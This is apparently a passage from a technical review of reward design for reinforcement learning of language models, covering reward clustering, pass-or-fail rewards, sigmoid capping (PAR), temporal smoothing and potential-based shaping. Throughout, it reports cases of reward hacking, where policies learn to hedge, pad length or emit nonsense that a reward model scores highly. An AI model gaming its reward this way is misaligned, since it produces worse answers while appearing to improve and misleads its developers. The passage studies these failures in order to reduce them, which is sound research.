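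Later work has strengthened the case against judging reward models by their accuracy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the policy's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A revised measure that ignored probably harmless mistakes usually predicted improvement better, but its correlation also stayed below 0.4.

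Shang and colleagues also prove that some errors in the reward speed up learning. In their simplified setting, training raises a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at a rate equal to the response's current probability times its advantage. The advantage here is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. The logit of a common, mediocre response can therefore rise much faster than that of a rare, excellent one.

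Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and many bad ones with a reward of −1 make up the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The best response's logit rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre one's at 0.20 × 1.42 = 0.284, about 17 times as fast. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the best one becomes even rarer, and training can stall for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, its logit falls slightly instead, and the policy moves directly toward the best response.

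The same reasoning applies to partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model with GRPO on prompts that each imposed two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint the response met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier than the other, partial credit could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. In some other runs with one much easier constraint, however, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed. When the two constraints were about equally easy, both versions tended to work. The all-or-nothing reward also requires the model to meet both constraints occasionally at the start, because otherwise the model never receives a reward.

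A coarser reward can train a better policy when it merges the right levels. The designer has to know which half-right responses the policy already produces too easily, and withhold credit from those. Random label errors are not targeted in this way. They are as likely to raise the score of a common bad response as to lower the score of a common mediocre one, and Shang and colleagues show that a bad response with a middling score can stall training in the same way. Only two of these experiments, by Coste and colleagues and in *AlpacaFarm*, tested random errors in preference labels. Neither found that the errors improved the policy, and both suggest that they increase reward gaming.

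## Reward-model scores rounded into grades

A designer who knows which partly correct responses cause trouble can withhold credit from them by hand. But with a learned reward model, the designer usually sees only scores, and some differences between them are meaningless. In the most direct test of coarsening so far, Viswanathan and colleagues examined whether merging such scores into a few grades trains better policies.

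### Different scores for equally good answers

The main example is a request to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Many answers are equally right because the tournament has separate singles and doubles titles. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly better than Farah.

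Viswanathan and colleagues measure two properties of a reward model separately. *Discriminative ability* is the chance that the better of two responses outscores the other by more than some tolerance ε. *Specificity* is the chance that two equally good responses score within ε of each other. For a score *r* and a true quality *u*,

$$D(\varepsilon)=P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a)>u(b)\big), \qquad S(\varepsilon)=P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\varepsilon \,\big|\, u(a)=u(b)\big).$$

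A reward model with low specificity is *oversensitive*, meaning it often scores equally good responses differently. The Wimbledon example has six right answers and two wrong ones. With a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 correctly separates ten of the twelve right–wrong pairs, but it treats no more than a quarter of the pairs of equally good answers as ties. Most reward-model benchmarks assume that one response is always better, so they mainly measure how well a model tells better responses from worse ones.

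Oversensitivity matters more because the meaningless score differences are systematic errors rather than independent noise, so a policy can learn to exploit them. This can happen even if the reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and hedging words such as "possibly" add 0.4 to either. A policy that is right 90% of the time and never hedges averages 0.9. One that is right 80% of the time and always hedges averages 1.2, so training favors it. If scores above 0.5 are rounded to 1 and the rest to 0, a hedged wrong answer still gets 0, and the two policies average 0.9 and 0.8.

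### Where the boundary has to go

The theory behind this treats a score as true quality plus a limited error:

$$r(y) = s\,u(y) + d + \eta(y), \qquad |\eta(y)| < s/2.$$

A response of quality *u* scores *su* + *d* + η, where *u* is a whole number, *s* is the number of points each step of quality is worth, *d* is a constant and η is an error smaller than *s*/2 in either direction. If there are only two levels of quality, wrong responses (*u* = 0) score within *s*/2 of *d*, and right ones (*u* = 1) score within *s*/2 of *d* + *s*. These ranges don't overlap, so a pass mark at the midpoint, *d* + *s*/2, passes every right response and fails every wrong one. All responses on the same side of the mark get the same reward. Discriminative ability and specificity are therefore both 1.

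Raw scores can't achieve this at any tolerance. If the errors are spread evenly over their range and the tolerance is in units of *s*, then

$$D(\varepsilon) = 1-\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2, \qquad S(\varepsilon) = \varepsilon(2-\varepsilon).$$

When the tolerance ε is zero, the order is perfect but no two responses ever tie. Raising ε ties more equally good pairs but also starts to erase real differences. The average of the two measures is ½ + ε − ¾ε², which peaks at 5/6 when ε is 2/3.

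The advantage is smaller if the errors follow a normal distribution, because some of them then cross the midpoint. With a standard deviation of half of *s*, the midpoint pass mark averages 0.72 and raw scores average at most 0.68. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the pass mark always has the higher average, although the margin can be as small as about 0.01 for a poor reward model and approaches zero as the reward model nears perfection. Weighting both kinds of mistake equally in this average is also a choice. In this example, the pass mark ranks right answers above wrong ones only 71% of the time, while raw scores with no tolerance do so 92% of the time.

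All this assumes the designer can find the midpoint. Suppose the errors are again limited and evenly spread, but the pass mark is at the average score of the right responses. Half of the right responses then fail, so two right responses get different rewards half the time. The average difference in reward between two right responses is then as large as the average gap between right and wrong ones. With raw scores it was a third as large, so this pass mark makes the meaningless differences matter more.

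### Grouping scores when nobody knows the boundary

In practice the designer doesn't know *s* or *d*, and they can change from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group the scores separately for each prompt, without retraining the reward model. Their algorithm, *reward clustering*,

1. scores each response four times, with a random 2% of the network's units switched off each time (a technique called dropout), and uses the spread of the scores to estimate their uncertainty;
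2. estimates, for every pair of responses, the probability that their scores differ by less than a margin Δ;
3. merges responses into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a cutoff *p*\*;
4. ranks the clusters by average score and gives them consecutive whole numbers as rewards.

If the scores of responses *i* and *j* have means μ and standard deviations σ, the probability in the second step is

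$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta-(\mu_i-\mu_j)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1, Δ is 10 and *p*\* is 0.8. Two scores that are 4 points apart, each with a standard deviation of 3, have a 92% chance of being within the margin, so the algorithm can merge them. If they are 7 points apart, the chance is 76% and they stay separate.

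The rule merges two scores only when they are likely enough to be close, so greater uncertainty makes merging less likely. If the standard deviations in the example rise to 6, even two identical scores have only a 76% chance of being within the margin, so they get different grades. A rule meant to ignore unreliable differences would instead merge scores more readily as uncertainty grew. Most of the rule's effect may therefore come from the margin Δ. Varying the number of dropout passes between 3 and 12 made almost no difference to the benchmark results for Skywork V1, which fits this explanation. Viswanathan and colleagues chose Δ and *p*\* for each reward model with the help of 13 handwritten prompts.

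They first tested the algorithm on the "Ties" prompts in *RewardBench 2* (2025), a reward-model benchmark. Each prompt is a question with several equally right answers and some wrong ones. The table gives discriminative ability and then specificity, both in percent, with a tolerance of 10% of the score spread.

| Reward model | Raw scores | Clustered | Split at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2 / 42.4 | 97.4 / 52.5 | 67.6 / 60.4 |
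| Skywork V2 | 98.1 / 45.2 | 96.0 / 50.4 | 67.3 / 60.1 |
| GRM | 97.0 / 41.4 | 82.6 / 78.5 | 66.5 / 59.4 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3 / 35.4 | 85.4 / 56.0 | 65.7 / 58.7 |

Clustering raised the average of the two measures for all four reward models. It did little harm with the Skywork models, but it also helped them little. Passing the top half and failing the rest was worse than leaving the scores alone. A median split always passes four answers out of eight, so it passes two wrong ones if only two are right and fails two right ones if six are. Any grouping that keeps the scores in order can at most tie Farah and Sock, so it can't correct a mistake like that one.

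Clustering lowered every reward model's score on the benchmark's own combined measure, taking GRM from 67.7 to 45.1. Most of that score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, so a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the prompt. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the gaps among the right ones. *RewardBench 2* includes this part so that training will push harder toward correctness than toward a narrower range of correct answers. Whether clustering is an improvement depends on how much harm a false tie does compared with a false difference, which a benchmark of fixed answers can't measure.

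### What the grades did in training

Viswanathan and colleagues next built reward models with a known fault. In most of the training pairs, the preferred response followed precise instructions and the other didn't. In the rest, the two responses were equally correct or equally incorrect, and the preferred one hedged more. These spurious pairs made up 10% of the training data for one reward model and 20% for another.

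With 20%, a policy trained on the raw scores first got better at following instructions, then got worse as it learned to hedge. When asked a riddle, it replied, "I am a casino possibly a nightclub but likely a casino." The policy trained on clustered scores hedged less and kept its accuracy. With 10%, raw scores still reduced accuracy, but without such obviously excessive hedging. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler remedy, worked well with 10% but very badly with 20%.

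This is good evidence that grades can suppress a small, easily learned bias. But the test was favorable, because the researchers made the bias weaker than the true signal, as their theory assumes.

In the more realistic experiment, Viswanathan and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on 60,000 prompts. Half came from mathematics and instruction-following datasets, and half were real users' requests. The researchers tried four existing reward models, each with a weak and a strong KL penalty, and ran every combination three times. They tested the policies on three benchmarks, which gave 24 comparisons between raw and clustered scores. Clustered scores did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 comparisons, and the researchers count the other 14 as unchanged and none as worse. Training with clustered scores took about 15% longer.

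One standard deviation is a lenient criterion with three runs. Chance alone could produce a few such gains among 24 comparisons, though probably not ten gains and no losses. The comparisons are also not independent, because they come from only eight pairs of training set-ups.

The criterion also hides a large failure. With Skywork V2 and the strong penalty, accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, averaged 51.6% for raw scores and 33.4% for clustered ones. The criterion counts this as unchanged because the clustered runs had a standard deviation of 28.3. Two runs near 50% and one near zero would give about those figures. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model answering the worked examples in the prompt instead of the question, a fault that also affected some runs with raw scores. They may well be right, but three runs are too few to tell whether clustering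 affects how often the fault occurs.

Some of the gains are only reductions in the damage done by training. With GRM and the weak penalty, clustering raised accuracy on MATH from 39.5% to 45.9%, but the model had scored 47.2% before training. Strengthening the KL penalty helped more than clustering, raising accuracy to 48.5% with raw scores, and doing both gave 49.0%. With ArmoRM, the strong penalty was not enough. Training on raw scores gave an average of 20.8%, compared with 45.1% for clustered scores. With Skywork V1 and the strong penalty, clustering added only 0.7 points to 51.9%. Rounding seems to help most when the reward model is poor or the penalty is weak. All these results come from one base model and one training algorithm.

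### Eight responses, four ways of scoring them

GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Suppose a policy writes eight responses to one prompt. Two are right, two are partly right and four are wrong. Half of each kind contain hedging, and the reward model wrongly adds 0.1 to the scores of those responses. The table shows each response's GRPO advantage under four scoring rules. The three-grade rule rounds each score to 0 (wrong), 1 (partly right) or 2 (right), with boundaries at 0.35 and 0.75.

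| Response | Raw score | Advantage, raw | Three grades | Pass mark at 0.75 | Median split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, hedged | 1.00 | +1.64 | +1.51 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Right, plain | 0.90 | +1.34 | +1.51 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Partly right, hedged | 0.60 | +0.45 | +0.30 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Partly right, plain | 0.50 | +0.15 | +0.30 | −0.58 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, hedged (two) | 0.20 | −0.75 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
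| Wrong, plain (two) | 0.10 | −1.04 | −0.90 | −0.58 | −1.00 |

With raw scores, hedging adds 0.30 to a response's advantage at every level of quality. All three coarser rules remove this bonus, but the strict pass mark also removes the credit for partly right responses, and the median split gives right responses no more credit than partly right ones.

The choice of rule matters more when the policy is very good or very bad. Suppose all eight responses are right and four are hedged. The hedged responses score 1.00 and the plain ones 0.90, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1, so the whole training signal for that prompt favors hedging. Under the three-grade rule or the strict pass mark, all eight responses tie and the model learns nothing from the prompt, which is better because every response is already right.

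If two responses are partly right and six are wrong, the strict pass mark again produces a tie, but this time the tie wastes a useful prompt. Three grades would give the partly right responses an advantage of +1.73.

Such ties can affect a large share of the responses in a training run. *PAPO* (2026) measured them in a 7-billion-parameter model trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% during training, and accuracy leveled off at around the same time. Some of these ties are unavoidable, because a model that solves a problem every time can't learn more from a right-or-wrong reward on it.

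Rounding also fails to protect against a bias large enough to push a score across a boundary. If hedging added 0.3 to a score, a partly right response that hedged would score 0.80, pass the 0.75 mark, and earn the same reward as a right answer.

Another way to keep GRPO from magnifying small score differences is to skip its division by the standard deviation. In the group of eight right answers, the advantages for hedging would then be +0.05 and −0.05 instead of +1 and −1. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that this improved both the quality and variety of responses with an ordinary continuous reward model, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) attributes reward gaming in image generation to the same magnification, which pushed a model toward extreme images when scores were nearly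 identical. The clustering experiments all used standard GRPO, so they can't show whether this simpler change would have worked as well as rounding.

### Pass-or-fail rewards in other experiments

*Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a second test of rounding, in a chatbot designed for emotional support. Its reward model, WorldPM, estimated the probability that a response was better than a reference answer. The paper compared training the policy on this probability with training it on a discrete reward that recorded only which answer was better. The discrete reward worked better and delayed reward gaming.

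The gaming in these experiments mostly consisted of writing longer and longer responses. The better answers in WorldPM's training data were usually longer, and the model came to overvalue length. When the reward is a probability, it keeps rising as a response gets longer, such as from 90% to 99%, while a pass-or-fail reward stops rising once the response beats the reference. But extra length can still help a weak response beat the reference, which may be why gaming started later instead of disappearing. The evidence comes from training curves for a single reward model.

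WorldPM chose the better response in 98% of test pairs, compared with 93% for a second reward model that reasoned in words before giving a verdict, but the second model was much harder to game. Zhang, Sun and colleagues used the second model with pass-or-fail verdicts. This rounding may have helped make it harder to game, but the two models also differed in many other ways.

Larger differences appear in work on factual errors. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, gave a response a reward of 1 if a checker found no contradiction between it and a set of web pages, and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a continuous reward, the share of the response's claims that the evidence supported. An 8-billion-parameter model trained in long-form writing got 45.8% of its claims wrong with the pass-or-fail reward and 51.7% with the continuous one. Its scores on AlpacaEval,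 a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4% and 22.8% respectively.

The pass-or-fail reward is strict. A response with 20 claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, passes only 36% of the time. A response that makes no claims always passes, so training might push the policy to stop saying anything. Chen, Asai and colleagues relied on a KL penalty to prevent this, and the trained model made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones.

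They argue that partial credit encourages changes of style that mislead a continuous scorer. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rounding, because the two rewards used different checks. One looked at the whole response, and only for contradictions with the documents, while the other extracted each claim and looked for support. A cleaner test would have applied a pass mark to the continuous score.

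*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models, describes a search agent trained on an F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one. The reward held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The guide still recommends rewards with a range because they avoid ties, but only if a higher score always requires getting closer to a correct answer.

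### When finer scores did better

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found an advantage for finer rewards. They trained two small language models to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. A language-model judge checked each response against a list of criteria, giving either a true-or-false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10 for each one. Ratings produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons. They did so in seven of the eight comparisons that used the stronger of two judges, but in only three of the eight that used the weaker one.

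The ratings were no more accurate than the true-or-false verdicts, and with the stronger judge they agreed less often with a panel of larger models. But they produced fewer ties, which Zhang, Li and colleagues think explains much of the benefit. Most of the gains were small, and the largest was about three points out of 100. The true-or-false version was also less coarse than it sounds because the reward added up verdicts on several criteria, so a response that met three criteria out of five scored higher than one that met two. The results support using finer grades within each criterion, but the experiment did not compare them with a single pass mark for the whole response.

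A long scale doesn't guarantee fine distinctions. In an experiment from *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a language-model judge gave 731 descriptions a score of 9 and 274 a score of 0. When descriptions were paired by these scores, half of the pairs were ties. When the same judge compared two descriptions directly, it almost never declared a tie, and its choices were more accurate than its scores. So some of the tied scores hid differences that the judge could detect.

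Researchers who build reward models often treat ties as a fault. *IRPM* (2026), which describes a rubric-based scoring model, reports ties in 8.2% of pairs and reduces them by averaging eight scores. It suggests that the remaining ties probably reflect real ambiguity. Averaging is a sensible way to recover differences hidden by a judge's random variation, but it would also make any consistent bias toward length or style show more clearly in the scores.

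### How many grades to use

The number of useful grades depends partly on how many levels the judge can reliably tell apart. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a research agent whose developers began with three grades for each criterion: fully, partially and not satisfied. Strong models agreed less with one another and with human experts about the middle grade, so the developers merged it with one of the other two, depending on the criterion. They report that this made the rewards clearer and training faster.

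Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, recommends keeping at least three grades because two can hide changes in the underlying scores. Suppose a judge has an unreported score for each criterion and announces only whether it clears a cutoff. If training stretches the scores, doubling each one's distance from the cutoff, no verdict changes and the stretch goes unnoticed. A middle grade adds a second cutoff, which some of the scores would then cross. Cole proves that if scores are normally distributed, two cutoffs are enough to reveal any such stretch. In tests based on a judge with seven criteria and two sets of problems, all 14 artificial stretches were undetectable with two grades and detectable with three.

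This argument is about noticing changes in a policy, not its incentives. Under a pass-or-fail signal, a change that alters no verdict earns no extra reward, so the policy has no incentive to make it. A designer could train on two grades and still record three or more for monitoring.

Monitoring finer scores, even continuous ones, won't distinguish a flattering style from a real improvement if both raise the score on every criterion in the same proportions. Cole constructed two hypothetical policies whose grades matched exactly but whose predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Searches of real training outputs found no exact match of this kind, though a partial match could still mislead. Telling such policies apart requires evidence from outside the judge, such as problems with known answers that the designer has kept out of training.

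## Rewards capped at the top or smoothed over time

Rounding removes small differences in score all along the scale, while a cap removes them only at the top, where a policy tends to end up when it games a reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists rewards that level off among the ways to keep strong optimization from turning small flaws in a reward into systematic exploitation. Smoothing over time addresses a different problem, which is that the exact moment a reward arrives can be too hard to predict. It blurs the timing of the reward and leaves its size alone.

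### A reward that levels off

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of transforming a reward model's score before training on it. Their own method, Preference as Reward (PAR), also scores a reference response, which the model wrote as it stood before reinforcement learning. It then passes the difference through a sigmoid:

$$r_{\mathrm{RL}} = \sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}})}}.$$

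The result is the reward model's estimate of how likely a person is to prefer the new response to the reference. PAR averages this over ten references by default, though a single reference works about as well.

A response that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.50. One that scores 5 points higher gets 0.9933, and one that scores 10 points higher gets 0.99995, so the first 5 points add 0.493 to the reward and the next 5 add only 0.0067. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, an extra 5 points would multiply the odds of a response by about 5 × 10²¹ if the raw score were the reward, while an extra 0.0067 multiplies them by 1.07.

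The sigmoid is steepest at zero, where training starts because the policy and the reference model are then identical. The policy therefore learns quickly at first and gains less and less as the score rises.

### What the cap prevented

In the main experiment, Fu and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for one pass through about 33,000 examples. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict future reward, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual reward and that prediction. Another language model then compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning. The win rates below adjust for response length.

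| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running average | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running average and standard deviation | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from a reward model made by averaging several models' weights | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 between its lowest and highest values so far | 67.0% |
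| PAR | 70.8% |

The raw-score policy had learned to write nonsense that the reward model scored highly. Asked for presentation slides about chips in aerospace, it wrote "celestial gardens for efficient holographic compass landmarks". But at its best point during training, it had won 70.5% of comparisons. All the methods had similar peaks, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR doesn't raise the peak. A designer who stopped training at the right moment would have done about as well without PAR. Finding that moment requires a measure of quality other than the reward, and PAR makes the timing matter less. PAR still worked well after a second pass through the data, when the 0-to-1 rescaling and the averaged reward model had begun to fail.

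Clipping probably failed to reduce gaming because its limits rose with the average score. With a standard deviation of 1, the ceiling is 4 when scores average 3, but 9 once the policy has pushed the average up to 8. Gaming typically began when the raw score reached about 6, and a fixed ceiling of 5 reduced it.

A ceiling is not enough by itself, however. Fu and colleagues also tried a bounded curve that rises slowly at first and steeply later, and the policy exploited it. The log-sigmoid reward levels off just as PAR does, with both rising by 0.0067 between 5 and 10 points above their references, but the policy trained on it ended below the starting model. Two differences from PAR could each explain this result. Log-sigmoid uses a higher reference, at the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so it keeps rising up to higher scores. It also has no floor, so a very bad response loses far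 more than it would under PAR.

PAR also works partly like a stronger KL penalty. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so PAR shrinks every difference in score at least fourfold while leaving the penalty unchanged. Raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also reduced gaming. But PAR reached similar raw scores to the policy trained with the heavier penalty and won more often, so the sigmoid's shape seems to help too.

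The protection is incomplete. The reward model's estimated preference tracked actual win rates only up to about 0.8. A lead of just 1.4 points is enough to reach 0.8, and the PAR reward can still rise by up to 0.2 beyond that. The chatbot in *Echo-N1*, which was trained on the same kind of probability, still gamed its reward.

### Less gaming or a steadier critic?

Capping rewards could help in two ways. It removes the extra reward for extreme scores, and it makes the critic's prediction task easier. Large rewards produce large prediction errors, which can make the policy's updates erratic.

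When a policy is gaming the reward, the reward rises as quality falls, but both fall if training has broken down. In the main experiment, the raw scores under clipping and the log-sigmoid kept rising as the win rates fell, so those policies were gaming the reward. A revised version of the paper adds tests with A2C, a simpler algorithm that also uses a critic. In these tests, Gemma2-2B trained on raw scores first gamed the reward, with its score rising from 4.5 to 5.5 as its win rate fell. Training then broke down, the score dropped to 1.7, and the win rate ended at 40%. With PAR, the win rate stayed near 74%.

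PAR helped less under GRPO, which has no critic. For Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with raw scores fell from 68% to 52%. PAR's win rate also fell, but only to about 62%. Both rewards were fairly stable for the two Gemma models. For Qwen3-4B, raw scores finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% to 81%. This suggests that a good part of PAR's advantage under PPO and A2C comes from a steadier critic.

GRPO can undo the cap, however, which complicates the comparison. Suppose three responses beat the reference by 5 points and a fourth beats it by 10. PAR shrinks the gap between the fourth response and the others to 0.0067, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which gives the fourth response the same advantage, +1.73, as it would have with raw scores. The cap survives in a more varied group. With leads of 0, 1, 5 and 10, it reduces the last response's advantage over the third from 1.27 to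 0.03. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also notes that GRPO's normalization affects transformed continuous rewards but does not generally cancel the transformation. The cap stops working when every response in a group scores very high, which is when gaming is most likely.

A hard ceiling at 5 would prevent this by making the four responses in the first group tie, but it would lose the training signal from that prompt if one response really was better. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines the same problem in groups where every answer is right, and considers restoring a signal by adding artificial responses with zero reward. A designer can also keep PAR and skip the division, as *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* did with ordinary reward-model scores. The best response in the first group would then have an advantage of only 0.005.

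Gaming can occur without an unstable critic. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model with no critic and no division by the standard deviation. The score from the reward model kept rising, but results on an outside test of creative writing fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". Results in clinical counseling declined similarly. These losses are much milder than Gemma2-2B's, although the models and tests are too different for a direct comparison.

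Their remedy makes the reward more precise. During training, a language model lists habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and each response loses half a point for every listed habit it shows. This raised the final creative-writing result to 60.5, above the best result with the reward model alone. PAR doesn't require this search for habits, but it can't distinguish good high-scoring responses from bad ones.

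### Spreading a rare reward over several steps

Some agents learn a *world model*, which predicts the consequences of their actions, and then practice in imagined episodes. Those episodes need rewards, so the agents also have to learn to predict the reward.

Rewards are hard to predict when they are rare. Suppose a robot earns 1 point at the instant a block touches a bin, and its camera can't show exactly when that happens. Predicting the reward one step early gives a total squared error of 2 (1 for the false reward and 1 for the missed one). Predicting no reward at all gives an error of only 1, so the predictor learns to ignore the event.

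Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023), in *DreamSmooth*, replace each reward with a weighted average of the rewards around it:

$$\tilde r_t = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i\, r_{t+i}, \qquad \sum_{i=-L}^{L} f_i = 1.$$

If smoothing spreads a one-point reward evenly over nine steps, each step has a reward of 1/9. A prediction that is one step early is now wrong only at the two ends, so its total squared error is 0.025, compared with 0.111 for predicting zero reward throughout.

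Lee and colleagues added smoothing to DreamerV3, a leading algorithm of this kind at the time. The agent learned faster and performed better at three tasks: doing a series of desk chores with a robot arm, turning a block in a robot hand, and loading rocks into a truck. Smoothing made little difference on 13 standard benchmark tasks where rewards were already easy to predict. The three main comparisons used only three runs each, but further tests supported the explanation. A larger reward predictor barely helped, and training the predictor on rare rewards more often helped less than smoothing did.

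Smoothing hurt performance in Crafter, a survival game that rewards each of 22 achievements once, even though the predictor recognized rewards more reliably for 15 of the 19 achievements that agents reached. The likely reason is that smoothing in both directions gives part of a reward before the agent has earned it, so the predictor began to predict rewards that never came. Of the smoothing windows that Lee and colleagues compared, the best spread the reward only over later steps, and the worst spread it only over earlier ones.

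*CompilerDream* (2024) smooths rewards for an agent that chooses a sequence of compiler optimizations, most of which change nothing. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) applies a related idea to text by training a reward model whose score changes gradually over a response. But *SLOPE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) found no significant gain from smoothing on robot-arm tasks that reward only final success. In the three tasks where DreamSmooth did well, the agent also received smaller rewards for making progress. Smoothing spreads a reward only a few steps in either direction, so it can't guide an agent that is still far from the goal.

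### When a changed reward keeps the same best policy

Rewarding progress can guide an agent, but it can also backfire. Fu and colleagues describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle ended up riding in circles because it was rewarded for moving toward a goal and not penalized for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds

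$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters. Riding 10 meters toward the goal then earns 10 points and riding back loses 10, so a full circle earns nothing.

Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes the total added as

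$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

where *T* is the number of steps. The policy doesn't control the starting state, so the second term is the same for every policy. The first term disappears if the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, a condition that *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses. The best policy therefore stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

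Smoothing that only delays a reward has this safe form. Suppose a reward of 1 is split, with half delivered at once and half a step later. The potential is minus the amount earned but not yet delivered, so it falls to −0.5 with the first half and returns to zero with the second. This potential depends on earlier events as well as the current state, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the guarantee still holds. The exception is when part of the reward is still undelivered at the end of the episode. One DreamSmooth setting delivers 70% of a reward immediately, so a reward on the last step loses the other 30%.

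Smoothing that gives the agent part of a reward early has no such guarantee, because the early part depends on what the policy will do next. An agent training in its world model might receive that part and then never earn the reward. Lee and colleagues argue that the best policy stays the same anyway because smoothing never changes an episode's total reward. That is true except near the end of an episode, where their method fills the missing steps by repeating the last reward. With an equally weighted nine-step window, a reward on the final step counts for 1.67 times its value and one on the step before for only 0.67 times, so an agent can gain by delaying a reward until the final step.

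Li and colleagues instead used potentials based on the agent's optimistic estimates of future reward. On one set of simulated robot-arm tasks, their method averaged a 92% success rate, compared with 55% for the method it builds on.

A reward can resemble potential-based shaping without qualifying for its guarantee. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, rewarded language-model agents for improvements in predicting what they would observe next. This bonus could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward, compared with 10 for completing the task. But the "potential" was a score of the agent's own predictions, so the theorem didn't apply. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, agents trained this way with standard GRPO learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks.

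GRPO's normalization, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, caused the damage. When every attempt in a group failed, the tiny prediction rewards made up most of the difference between attempts, and the division magnified them to full size. Cutting these rewards to a tenth changed nothing, while removing the division restored normal performance. Keeping a reward small and bounded therefore doesn't prevent this problem under standard GRPO.

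### What each does to a gamed reward

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that potential-based shaping shifts every policy's expected total reward by the same amount. This leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, which makes shaping safe but also means it can't reduce gaming, because a policy that ranks higher by gaming the reward still ranks higher after shaping.

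Temporal smoothing doesn't help with false rewards either. Suppose a robot earns 300 points for putting a block in a bin, but a faulty sensor gives it 3,000 for hitting the bin. Smoothing might spread the false reward over nine steps, but it still adds up to 3,000. The agent may even learn sooner to hit the bin, because the reward has become easier to predict.

A ceiling of 300 removes the extra reward for hitting the bin, but hitting it still earns as much as doing the job and may be easier. A designer who wants both a ceiling and smoothing should apply the ceiling first. If smoothing comes first, it spreads the false reward over nine steps at 333 points each, and a ceiling of 300 per step still lets through 2,700 points.

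## Verifiers that make random mistakes

The simplest way to test independent noise is to take an accurate right-or-wrong verifier and flip some of its verdicts at random. A short calculation predicts how the flips should affect a policy, and the experiments mostly agree with it as long as the errors are random.

### What random flips do to the average reward

Suppose the training code flips each verdict with probability *e*. A response with verdict *r* (1 or 0) then has an expected reward of

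$$(1-e)\,r + e\,(1-r) = e + (1-2e)\,r.$$

The formula also holds when *r* is how often a kind of behavior passes. If *e* is below one half, behavior that earned more reward on average before the flips still earns more after them.

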